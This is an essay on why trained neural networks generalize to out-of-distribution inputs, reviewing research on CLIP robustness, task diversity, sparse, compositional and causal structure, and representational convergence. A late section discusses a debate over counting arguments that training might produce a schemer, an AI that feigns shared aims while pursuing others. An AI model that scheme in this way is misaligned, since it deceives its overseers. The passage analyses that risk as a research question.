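Under some shifts, there is no clear linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested networks on tissue samples from a hospital absent from training and found that those with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the new samples. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs gave a linear fit with an R² of 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs.

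The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can even be negative. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where higher OOD accuracy came with lower in-distribution accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to produce a negative correlation. For language tasks, according to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), plotting one accuracy against the other may give a line, a line with a bend or a V, depending on the task and the model's size.

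A rising line is evidence that shortcuts seldom do much harm only if the shifted test changes the shortcuts in ways that would make models relying on them lose accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks do not include such changes. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them will pass a test made of new cows on new grass. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen uses this kind of case to argue against the assumption that training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

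Averages can hide the same problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of test examples on which the models with the best in-distribution accuracy did badly. They found groups with recognisable shared content in which higher in-distribution accuracy no longer went with higher out-of-distribution accuracy, although it did across the benchmark as a whole. They set aside examples that were simply hard to classify, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. A good score on a broad test therefore does not show that a model is reliable on each kind of input in it.

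### What made CLIP robust

The first large gains in effective robustness came from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It learned to match images with their captions from 400 million pairs. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models. They also lost less accuracy on sketches, artworks and objects in unusual positions.

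CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so its success did not show that broad data were responsible. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Random samples of the same dataset | None |
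| Captions in training | Captions against class labels on the same photographs | None |
| Wording of the phrases at test time | Over 100 experiments with different wordings | No real gain |
| Contrastive loss, which rewards similar representations for matching pairs | Several contrastive methods on ImageNet | Little or none |
| Source of the images | A broad Flickr collection against ImageNet | Clear gain |

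To compare training on captions with training on labels, Fang and colleagues built a dataset by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network to match the photographs with this text and another to predict their usual class labels. Both networks had roughly the same effective robustness, well below CLIP's. Starting the text-matching network with CLIP's trained text component raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

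They then tried to get the robustness without a language model. On about 15 million Flickr images, ordinary CLIP training gave 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the shifted tests. For the alternative, they trained a network on the images alone, then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and used any match as a label. This labelled only 11% of the images, but the network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on the shifted tests, with similar effective robustness.

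Some wordings of the phrases seemed to increase effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing in random guesses has the same effect, because random guessing is equally inaccurate on both tests.

These experiments are strong evidence that the source of the images explains robustness, at least to natural changes. But they used models far less accurate than the original CLIP, whose training data are private, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still treated the cause as an open question. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same division among a wider set of models. Those pretrained on any of six broad collections were robust to natural changes, unlike those pretrained on captioned ImageNet photographs. Further training on ImageNet reduced the broad models' robustness but did not eliminate it.

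*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models to changes other than natural ones. Perhaps CLIP's training data helped it handle particular kinds of variation rather than change in general.

These results don't show whether broad training data helps because it includes examples similar to the test inputs or because it keeps the model from learning shortcuts. Sketches differ from ImageNet photographs, but they appear on the web, so CLIP may have succeeded because it had already trained on similar ones. The varied backgrounds and styles in its training data may also have kept it from relying on features that work only in photographs. Distinguishing these explanations requires removing images that resemble the test sketches from the training data and retraining the model.

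### How many tasks are enough

In some experiments, researchers can control the variety of the training data exactly. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt gave inputs x with outputs w·x plus noise, and a transformer had to predict the output for the next x. The researchers trained the transformer on M different tasks and tested it on new ones.

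A memorising strategy would store all M lists and average them, giving each list wᵢ a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ (y − wᵢ·x)² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the examples in the prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise. No strategy does better on the training tasks. On new tasks, the best strategy is ridge regression, which estimates w from the prompt itself with a slight pull towards zero.

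Suppose each input is a single number and the only training tasks are y = x and y = 3x. If the prompt contains examples of y = 5x, the memorising strategy settles on 3x however many examples it gets, while ridge regression approaches 5x as the number of examples grows.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising strategy and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, it came to behave like ridge regression. Training on more examples from a fixed set of tasks made the transformer worse at new tasks if the set was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and better if the set was above it.

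Coverage of the space of tasks does not explain this well. The number of tasks needed to fill the space grows exponentially with the length of w, but the threshold rose only from about 16,000 tasks when w had 8 numbers to about 65,000 when it had 32. With about a million training tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression at every length, while the memorising strategy fell further behind. The transformer also beat a version of the memorising strategy that blurs each stored task by the best possible amount, so it was not just storing the tasks imprecisely.

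Memorising still gives the lowest possible expected error on the training tasks, whatever M is, so variety does not rule it out in the way that a blue pixel rules out the reversed classifier. Variety only makes the advantage of memorising smaller, and something in the learner then has to favour another strategy. Raventós and colleagues suspect an implicit bias of training. Adding weight decay lowered the threshold, and making small transformers deeper or wider raised it, perhaps because larger networks can memorise more tasks.

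The implications for language models are hard to determine because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody has a clear way to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them. Still, their results suggest that collecting more text of the same kinds could make a model worse at new tasks if the variety is too low.

### Broad pretraining in science

Scientific models often have to predict outside the range of their data, and recent work tries to address this by pretraining on broader data. *Teaching AI to Venture into Uncharted Chemical Territory* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study of alloys by Tasuku Sugiura and Teruyasu Mizoguchi at the University of Tokyo. They used three models already trained on millions of atomic structures to describe each alloy, then trained a simple model on those descriptions to predict formation energy, which indicates how readily elements combine into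 a material.

The simple model was trained on alloys in a public database in 2018 and tested on those added over the next three years. For alloys with formation energies outside the 2018 range, its error was 68% lower than a widely used neural network's. The breadth of the pretrained models only partly explains this, because the simple model could also extend trends beyond its training range. Mizoguchi said that the method works best when new materials share some structural or chemical features with familiar ones. It still performs poorly on elements that are rare in the training data, as one would expect if coverage matters.

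Pretraining can also give a model the wrong preference. Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, the values of sin(x) between −π and π. It continued the wave to 3π with an error of 8.9%, far below that of the network trained only on that range. They then gave it values over the same range from a polynomial that stays within about 1% of the sine wave there but diverges from it outside. TimesFM continued these values as a wave too, with an error of 99.8% relative to the polynomial. Its pretraining had apparently made it favour repeating patterns, which the polynomial does not have.

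### Why combinations still need explaining

No dataset can contain every combination of features. Ten attributes with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations, and a billion images would cover at most a tenth of them. For the rest, a learner has to combine familiar parts in new ways, and the training data again underspecify how it should do so.

Varied training data rules out some solutions that would fit narrower data, but it does not explain why the learner picks a good one from those that remain. Aguilar and colleagues therefore treat coverage as one of three necessary conditions; the others are a suitable representation of the data and a suitable class of models. A learner that treats the ten attributes separately has only a hundred values to learn about instead of ten billion combinations. Breadth does not explain why a network would treat them separately, or why its answers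 would then be right. Right answers also require that the attributes contribute separately to the label.

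## Regularities in the world as the explanation: sparse, compositional and causal structure

Whether attributes contribute separately to a label depends on the world, and on one view they usually do. On this view, the relations that people want machines to learn tend to depend on few things, consist of recurring parts, and stay fixed when circumstances change. If so, the No Free Lunch count is wrong to treat every function as an equally likely target, and a learner would need only a modest preference for such relations to be right about many inputs unlike its training data.

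### Rules that depend on few features

Aaronson and colleagues turn the first of these regularities into a theorem. Each input consists of n features, such as the pixels of an image or the columns of a table, and a rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. Suppose the true rule f is k-sparse, and so is the rule h that the learner picks. Let A be the set of features that f or h uses, which has at most 2k members. For some constant C,

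m ≥ C · (d + k log n) / ε · log(1/(δε))

training examples are enough, where d is the VC dimension of the rules available once someone has fixed which k features to use. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse h that fits all the examples errs on at most a fraction ε of test inputs, for any test distribution that gives the features in A the same joint distribution as in training. All the other features can change in any way, including to values that never occurred in training.

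The term k log n arises because the learner doesn't know in advance which k features matter. There are at most n^k ways to list k features out of n, and the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of n^k, which is k log n. For k = 10, going from a thousand features to a million multiplies the number of possible lists by about 10³⁰ but only doubles k log n, from 69 to 138.

The proof takes four steps:

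1. Whether h and f agree on an input depends only on the features in A, because neither rule uses any others.
2. Those features have the same distribution at test as in training.
3. So h and f agree equally often in both.
4. The classical bound limits how often they disagree in training, and therefore also at test.

The match does not have to be exact. As with the classical bound, somewhat more than 1/r times as many examples are enough if every relevant event is at least r times as probable in training as at test time. Here, only events that depend on the features in A are relevant, so a pixel with a new colour matters only if one of the two rules uses that pixel.

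The set A must include the features of the learned rule as well as those of the true one. In the red-pixel example, let x₁ be the animal and x₂ the colour of the pixel. The reversed rule h(x) = x₁ ⊕ x₂ fails once the pixel changes, even if the distribution of x₁ stays the same. The theorem does not rule out h, but its guarantee no longer applies, because x₂ belongs to A and its distribution has changed.

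Limiting the learner to k features can exclude h. If k = 1, h uses one feature too many, but if k = 2, the learner may choose either rule. If the true rule needs all k of its features to fit the training data, a learner limited to k features cannot add an idle pixel, but a learner with a looser limit can. Nobody knows the right k for photographs, so the learner would have to look for the sparsest rule that fits. Preferring the sparsest rule also excludes Goodman's "grue", which depends on an object's colour and on the time, while "green" depends only on the colour.

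### Few directions instead of few features

Sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. The average brightness of an image depends on every pixel, so a rule about brightness is not sparse, although it uses only one number. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to subspace juntas, which are rules of the form

f(x) = g(Wx)

where W is a matrix with k rows. Each row defines one weighted sum of the features, and the rule depends only on those k sums. For average brightness, W has a single row with equal weights. The proof carries over almost unchanged. A becomes the space spanned by the rows of both rules' matrices, and the data must have the same distribution in training and test after projection onto that space. In every perpendicular direction they can differ arbitrarily.

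Finding k unknown directions takes far more data than finding k unknown features. Aaronson and colleagues prove a bound in which the VC dimension grows with kn instead of k log n. With k = 10 and n = 1 million pixels, kn is 10 million, while k log n is about 138. The VC dimension must grow at least in proportion to n, because even rules that split the space with a flat boundary through the origin have a VC dimension of n.

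The function g also needs some restriction. Suppose g is fixed and alternates between 0 and 1 on successive intervals of length 1. Choosing the direction freely can still produce any labels for points at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on along a line, because the binary digits of the cosine of the angle between the direction and the line can encode the labels. The VC dimension is then infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

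### From California to Texas

To illustrate the theorem, Aaronson and colleagues used 2024 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained on about 81,000 Californians and tested on about 59,000 Texans. Each person had 711 features, only 287 of them from the set normally used for this task. The model was a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, so weakening the penalty let the model use more features. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, in per cent.

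| Features in use | New Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| 102 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 449 | 87.7 | 86.2 |
| 604 | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| 672 | 87.7 | 82.9 |
| 701 | 87.7 | 79.0 |
| 702 | 87.6 | 77.3 |

Beyond about 100 features, adding more barely improved performance in California and worsened it in Texas. The denser models also included features whose frequencies differed more between the two states, as one would expect from the theorem. But sparsity can't fully explain the results, because the models in the last two rows use almost the same number of features and still differ by 1.7 points. The penalty also shrinks the weights it does not remove, and large weights on rare features may cause some of the harm. Nobody knows which features the true rule uses, so the theorem's condition can't be checked on these data, and Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association.

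### Where the features come from, and who finds the rule

The theorem assumes that the features are given. This is reasonable for the census, because statisticians had already described each person using features such as occupation and hours worked. It is harder to justify for photographs. Whether a picture shows a cat does not depend on a few pixels, or on a few fixed weighted sums of pixels, because the cat can be anywhere and in any pose. The rule would be sparse if "contains a cat's ear" were a feature, but a network has to learn that feature first, and the theorem does not cover this step.

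*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes the idea that the world is simple from the idea that data sets are simple because of how people classify things and how they collect and assemble observations. The census experiment fits the second idea at least as well as the first.

The theorem also assumes a learner that returns a sparse rule, and Aaronson and colleagues leave the design of such learners as an open problem. Gradient descent alone is not obviously such a learner. In the linear model with duplicated features, it split the weight equally among the copies, which is about as far from sparse as possible. In the census experiment, sparsity came from a penalty the researchers added.

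A learner that always finds the sparsest rule can still find the wrong one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that a shortcut may have a shorter description than the true rule. The world's regularities therefore help only if the training data don't contain simpler, accidental ones.

### Rules built from small steps

Many useful rules depend on many features. Whether a string of 1,000 bits contains an odd number of 1s depends on every bit, so the rule is not sparse in Aaronson and colleagues' sense. But it can be computed by a chain of 999 steps that each combine two bits. *Position* (2025), which argues that theories of deep learning need this idea, calls a function compositionally sparse if it breaks down into steps that each depend on at most a small, constant number of variables, and the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the number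 of inputs. It cites a theorem that every efficiently computable function has this property, because the computation can be translated into a circuit of simple gates.

That theorem is only a limited explanation, because the classifier that reverses its answers when a pixel is not red is also efficient to compute and therefore compositionally sparse. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) mentions that natural tasks may have this structure because physical processes build large things from small ones through local interactions. It also warns that deep networks may not be able to learn such functions, even though they can represent them efficiently. Researchers have proposed staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, as one learnable class. Each term extends the one before, which gives training something to build on.

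### Parts that recur

Compositional structure matters most for unfamiliar inputs when the same parts appear in many combinations. If there are k factors with n values each, there are n^k combinations but only kn parts. A system that has learned the parts and how they combine can handle every combination.

A learner that has seen every part in training may still be unable to predict new combinations of those parts. For example, suppose the price of a lamp is the price of its base plus the price of its shade, and the training data contain bases A and B with shades 1 and 2, and bases C and D with shades 3 and 4. Raising the prices of A and B by £5 and lowering the prices of shades 1 and 2 by £5 leaves the price of every lamp in the training data unchanged, but adds £5 to the price of base A with shade 3. The data therefore do not determine that lamp's price, even if the learner knows that the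 prices add up. One more example, such as A with shade 3, would determine the prices of all the remaining combinations.

Networks show the same effect. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) describes networks trained on facts that left a rule ambiguous in this way. After further training with one added linking fact, the networks retrieved 77% to 100% of the held-out combinations, depending on the setting. Copies trained equally long without that fact retrieved 3% to 11%.

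Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether networks without built-in compositional structure can exploit recurring parts. Each part was a matrix of weights, and each task was a small network defined by the sum of a few of these matrices. The trained network received a description of the task and an input, and had to predict the small network's output. With 16 matrices and three per task, sufficiently large networks predicted the outputs of unseen combinations with an R² of at least 0.95, whether the description was a list, an English instruction or a few worked examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

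Larger networks did better on unseen combinations, although they also have more capacity to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues offer simplicity as an explanation. They prove that a network can compute all the tasks with a number of neurons proportional to the number of parts, whereas memorising each task separately takes exponentially many. They do not prove that gradient descent finds the smaller solution.

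The networks failed when a part was missing from training, and when one group of parts never appeared together with the rest, as with the lamps. They also did noticeably worse when a few parts were rare, though not when a few were especially common. All these tasks are artificial. Nobody knows what the parts of real data are, as Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody can check whether a training set links them.

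They tested image generators with prompts such as "a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". For each type of prompt, they measured how often the picture was right and how accurately a linear formula could read the requested elements from the model's internal activity. The two measures were correlated across types of prompt, with an R² between 0.49 and 0.76 for four models. When a generator failed to combine familiar things, its internal activity often didn't represent them separately.

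### More combinations, not more examples

Many combinations of objects and attributes are rare even in very large collections of photographs. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, note that LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, contains few or no examples of "tiny seat" or "melted apple". They trained image networks to name two attributes, such as colour and shape, and held out some combinations. Even with four times as many training images, accuracy was 60% to 80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones.

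That particular result isn't surprising, because each value occurred in only one combination, which made colour a perfect shortcut for shape. The more informative experiments varied the share of possible combinations in the training data. Below about 10%, the networks did no better than chance on the rest. Between 25% and 75%, they reached 60% to 80% accuracy, and only above 75% did they exceed 90% on most of the data sets. (The researchers also chose the best version of each network by its score on the test images, which makes these figures generous.)

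The networks that succeeded represented combinations additively, so the vector for a red square was close to the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square". Uselis and colleagues prove that if representations are perfectly additive and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value can be enough to get every other combination right. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that would be 200 combinations out of 10,000. But their networks developed this structure only after training on most of the combinations, when few were left to generalise to.

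Pretraining supplies some of the additive structure in advance. When Uselis and colleagues applied the two-combination method to pretrained models, the best model exceeded 90% on at least one attribute in every data set. CLIP was stronger on colour, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, was stronger on shape. No model came close to perfect on every attribute. In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that additive structure is necessary as well as helpful. They prove that, under standard training, a model that meets three conditions for handling unseen combinations must represent each attribute as a separate additive component, at right angles to the others. Pretrained models partly have this structure, and those with more of it do better on unseen combinations.

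In one experiment, robots generalized better to new commands when the vocabulary was larger. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes robots that learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always training on a third of the possible commands. With 17 words there were 180 possible commands, and the robots succeeded at 85.1% of those they had not been trained on. With 11 words there were 48, and success fell to 29%. The robots seem to have picked up the commands' shared structure when trained on 60 commands, but not when trained on 16.

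### New combinations that are not new

Some of the success on unseen combinations occurs because different sequences of operations can amount to the same function. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations to strings, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or returning the most common letter. If the most common letter in a string is a vowel, then keeping only the vowels and returning the most common one gives the same result as doing the two steps in the reverse order. A transformer that has learned one sequence can therefore get the other right without combining any operations.

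Transformers trained only on final answers succeeded on unseen sequences of operations largely to the extent that an equivalent sequence had been in training. When Pruthi and colleagues removed the equivalents, accuracy fell to nearly zero, even though the transformers had practised every operation and were perfect on the training sequences. This was a strict test, because two sequences counted as equivalent if they agreed on just 1% of strings, so the unseen sequences were very unlike anything in training. The effect also appeared in a more practical task, where Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters became much better at predicting the output of computer programs after fine-tuning on data that included equivalent programs.

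Writing out the intermediate results was only a partial solution, because transformers trained to do so also got worse as operations appeared in less familiar positions or next to less familiar operations. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a combination should count as new only if it computes a new function. By that standard, some published successes on new combinations involved familiar functions, and the coverage of the training data explains them.

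Networks can also have the right kind of representation and still fail. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) finds consistent evidence that networks encode information compositionally, but also describes a long record of failures on new combinations. One possible explanation it gives is that a network may form compositional representations only for combinations it has seen in training. Research reviewed in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) suggests that size alone does not fix this for questions that chain two facts. So the world's compositional structure makes success possible with little data, but networks use that structure only when the training data show enough of how the parts combine.

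### Relations that stay fixed

The third regularity concerns causes. Suppose a disease causes coughing in 80% of people who have it, and 10% of healthy people also cough. If 1% of people have the disease, someone with a cough has about a 7% chance of having it. In an epidemic where 20% have it, that chance rises to about 67%, even though the disease still causes coughing in 80% of the people who have it.

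A causal model takes advantage of this. It consists of a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes:

P(v₁, …, v_N) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | causes of vᵢ)

An intervention is a change imposed on a variable from outside. It replaces that variable's factor and leaves the other factors alone, a property called causal invariance. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) describes the hope that, if changes between training and use are interventions on a few variables, a learner with the right causal model will have to update only a few factors. The paper shows that a causal model does adapt much faster when the intervention is on the cause, as in the epidemic.

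Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that sufficiently robust success requires causal knowledge. Their agent observes some variables, is told which intervention has taken place, makes a decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is how far its average score falls below the best achievable average. If the agent has zero regret under every intervention in a large class, then in almost all environments one can work out, from its decisions alone, the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the score. If its regret is at most δ, one can recover an approximation whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

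The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its answer. Suppose an agent scores 1 for correctly saying whether the grass is wet, and we want to know p, the probability that a sprinkler makes it wet. We tell the agent that with probability q someone has dried the grass, and that otherwise someone has turned on the sprinkler. The grass is then wet with probability (1 − q)p, so an optimal agent says "wet" as long as this exceeds ½. If it switches to "dry" at q = 0.375, then 0.625p = 0.5 and p = 0.8. Repeating this with the sprinkler off shows whether the sprinkler affects how likely the grass is to be wet. Richens and Everitt extend the method backwards from the score to its causes, then to their causes, and so on.

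### How much the causal theorem explains

The theorem applies only to agents that succeed under a very wide range of changes, including interventions on every variable in the environment and random mixtures of those interventions. No existing system is nearly that robust. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still show some causal knowledge, but the theorem does not establish how much. A classifier can work on both sketches and photographs without having learned what causes what.

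Another strong assumption is that the agent is told about each intervention. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to detect changes with senses that are themselves part of the world. Richens and Everitt had already answered that an agent that succeeds without being told would also succeed if told, so the theorem covers it. They are right, but an agent that has to guess what has changed can seldom make the best possible decision for every change, so the theorem's premise will seldom hold.

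The same post argues that "world model" is a misleading term, because the theorem concerns only behaviour. An outsider who questions the agent can reconstruct a causal model, but the agent need not contain one that it consults. A huge table listing the best decision for every intervention would satisfy the theorem. Richens and Everitt say that the agent's policy is informationally equivalent to a causal model, a weaker claim than their title suggests. For evidence about internal representations, they cite Li and colleagues, who trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The transformer represented the board state internally, and when the researchers edited that representation, its predicted moves changed to match, even for boards outside the training distribution.

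The original theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as predictions. But *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends it to agents whose actions change the environment.

The theorem's largest gap is that it does not explain how a learner would acquire causal knowledge. Data from a single distribution often fit several causal graphs. If X and Y are correlated, for example, the same data can arise whether X causes Y or Y causes X, and more examples will not settle which without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt point out that their result therefore also implies a limit on learning, because a system trained on such data cannot be robust to all the relevant changes. Causal structure in the world explains success only where the learner can recover enough of that structure through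 its training data or its biases.

Giving a learner the correct causal graph does not always help. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models of an environment that were given the graph with models that were not. When the models could observe the whole environment, the graph made no direct difference to their errors on unfamiliar inputs. It helped when they could observe only part of the environment, or when the layout changed.

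### Do different models converge on the same representation?

If the world's structure explains why networks succeed on unfamiliar inputs, one might expect different networks to learn the same structure. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed this as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it, images and texts are different projections of one underlying reality. As models become larger and more capable, their internal representations should approach a common one that reflects the statistics of that reality, even if one model is trained only on images and another only on text.

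Researchers test this by giving two models the same items, such as photographs and their captions, and comparing how the models represent them. One method counts how many of an item's nearest neighbours in one model are also its neighbours in the other. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items in each model. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

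*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, is the best-known critique. It argues, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), that using larger models or comparing many layers raises similarity scores even when there is no real agreement. Gröger and colleagues estimated this effect by randomly shuffling which items correspond, and corrected for it. After the correction, CKA largely stopped rising with model size, but agreement about nearest neighbours still rose. On this account, models increasingly agree about which things are alike but not about the overall arrangement. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the correction can itself remove the trend, because it is applied to the highest score over many pairs of layers. They regard overall convergence as an open question.

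*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a different doubt, based on a comparison of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones (CKA of 0.864 against 0.612), so some of the similarity must come from shared architecture. The paper attributes the rest to shared statistics of the data, not to a common model of reality.

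*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar representations do not establish a single underlying reality. It offers a more modest reading, that models come to share a statistical model of whatever generated their observations. This reading would still support the idea that regularities outside the learner shape what it learns. But agreement between models is weak evidence that they will be right about unfamiliar inputs, because they may have learned the same shortcut, as the networks trained on digits paired with vehicles did.

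## Designers as the explanation: selection, iteration and intended function

People choose a system's training data, architecture and training procedure, test the result, and start again if it fails. One possible explanation for why trained systems succeed on unfamiliar inputs is therefore that somebody wanted them to. This could mean several things, and a dispute between two AI researchers shows how easily people confuse them.

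### A bias towards what people want

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute an argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI system that pretends to share people's aims while pursuing others. Its premise is that many more goals would lead a system to scheme than would not. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the argument's general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

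Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the 992 problems has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions give the wrong sum for nearly all other pairs, yet networks learn to add new pairs correctly.

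Networks generalize well even though they can represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new inputs. Belrose and Pope describe experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues "poisoned" networks by adding a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on a set of held-out examples. The poisoned networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%. The poisoned networks also made mistakes on examples that the added term didn't cover, and they usually lay close in parameter space to networks that generalized well.

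Belrose and Pope conclude that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want", because otherwise it would not be economically useful.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, objected to this sentence in the comments. He wrote that the inductive biases of networks almost certainly have nothing to do with what humans want as such, because that would be magic. Instead, people have become fairly good at guessing those biases. When a network generalises badly, engineers look at the data, suspect that they are too uniform in some respect, collect more varied data and try again. If the guess was right, the simplest solution that fits the new data is the one they want. Lin and colleagues' work on Sokoban went much like this, and varying the names of the moves largely fixed the failure.

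Nora Belrose replied that networks generalise as people want partly because people designed the architectures to be good, partly because brains work on similar principles, and partly because people and networks share a world and learn from similar data. None of this, she said, appeals to magic. Another commenter objected that designers choose architectures by particular measures, such as error on a test set, and a system can do well on those and still behave badly elsewhere. The commenter added that human brains are far more like bears' brains than like networks, yet nobody would trust a bear to generalise nicely. Belrose answered that she meant specifically that brains and networks both start from random settings and learn through many small local changes, though that seems to be true of bears' brains as well.

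A defender of the disputed sentence compared it to someone saying that the routes they take home are strongly biased towards being short, because otherwise they wouldn't take them. That remark is true, and it does not imply that wanting a route to be short makes it short. Kokotajlo accepted the comparison but thought it showed the weakness of the argument. If someone plans to try a new route, and a friend gives reasons to think it will be long, the shortness of the old routes does not answer those reasons.

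Kokotajlo's own comparison was with guns. The laws of ballistics are the same whatever the target, so they do not bias projectiles towards the targets people want to hit. Guns are useful in war because gunners know those laws well enough to aim. He would accept a similar claim about deep learning, although he doubted that anyone understands networks as well as gunners understood cannon in 1850.

By this point neither side believes that wanting something directly affects a network. They disagree about how much past success shows about new kinds of case, and Kokotajlo seems right that one has to look at the particular case. But his comparison with a gunner is incomplete, because the gunner's choice of angle and charge determines where the shot lands, whereas 992 sums are only about one in 100,000 of the answers the network has to give. If each design filled in the rest at random, it would have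 one chance in 19,999 of getting a particular unseen sum right, and about one in 400 million of getting two right. Even the best of a million such designs would probably not get both right.

Engineers can steer a learner towards the function they intend only because it already favours functions like addition, and Belrose and Pope are right that this bias is real and helpful. Calling it a bias towards what humans want describes which functions it favours without explaining why it favours them. If the world follows simple rules, people will often want simple rules, and a learner biased towards simple rules will often produce them, without either preference causing the other.

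### Changing the wish and keeping the weights

"It succeeds because its designers wanted it to" can be a claim about causes, selection or standards. As a claim about causes, it means that the designers' wishes led them to choose an architecture, data and tests that produced success. As a claim about selection, it means that designers threw away the failures, so the systems that remain look reliable. As a claim about standards, it means that the designers' wishes define what success is.

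A trained network's weights and input determine its output (or, if it chooses words partly at random, the probability of each output). If only the designer's wishes changed, the network would respond to the input as before, but whether its output counted as a success could change. In the same way, a gunner who changes targets while the cannonball is in the air doesn't change where it lands, but may change whether it hits the target.

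| What the designer's wish is supposed to do | What changes if the wish changes and the weights do not |
|---|---|
| Cause success through architecture, data and tests | Nothing, because those choices have already had their effect |
| Decide which systems survive | Which system people keep, but not what any system outputs |
| Define success | Whether each output is right |

Shah and colleagues provide a real example. They trained networks on images that each paired a digit with a vehicle, then tested them on images that broke the pairing. With the same weights, the networks performed perfectly if the task was to identify the digit, but no better than guessing if it was to identify the vehicle.

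Designers' wishes can still cause success, but the table shows that they do so earlier, through the weights, so the wish has to change before training to have an effect. A designer who wanted the network to name the vehicle could have mixed the pairs in the training images, which would have produced a different network. The poisoned networks are an even clearer example. Goldstein and colleagues wanted networks that failed on new examples, and had to change the loss to get them from an architecture that normally succeeds. If they had left the loss alone, the networks would have scored 98.5% even though the designers wanted them to fail.

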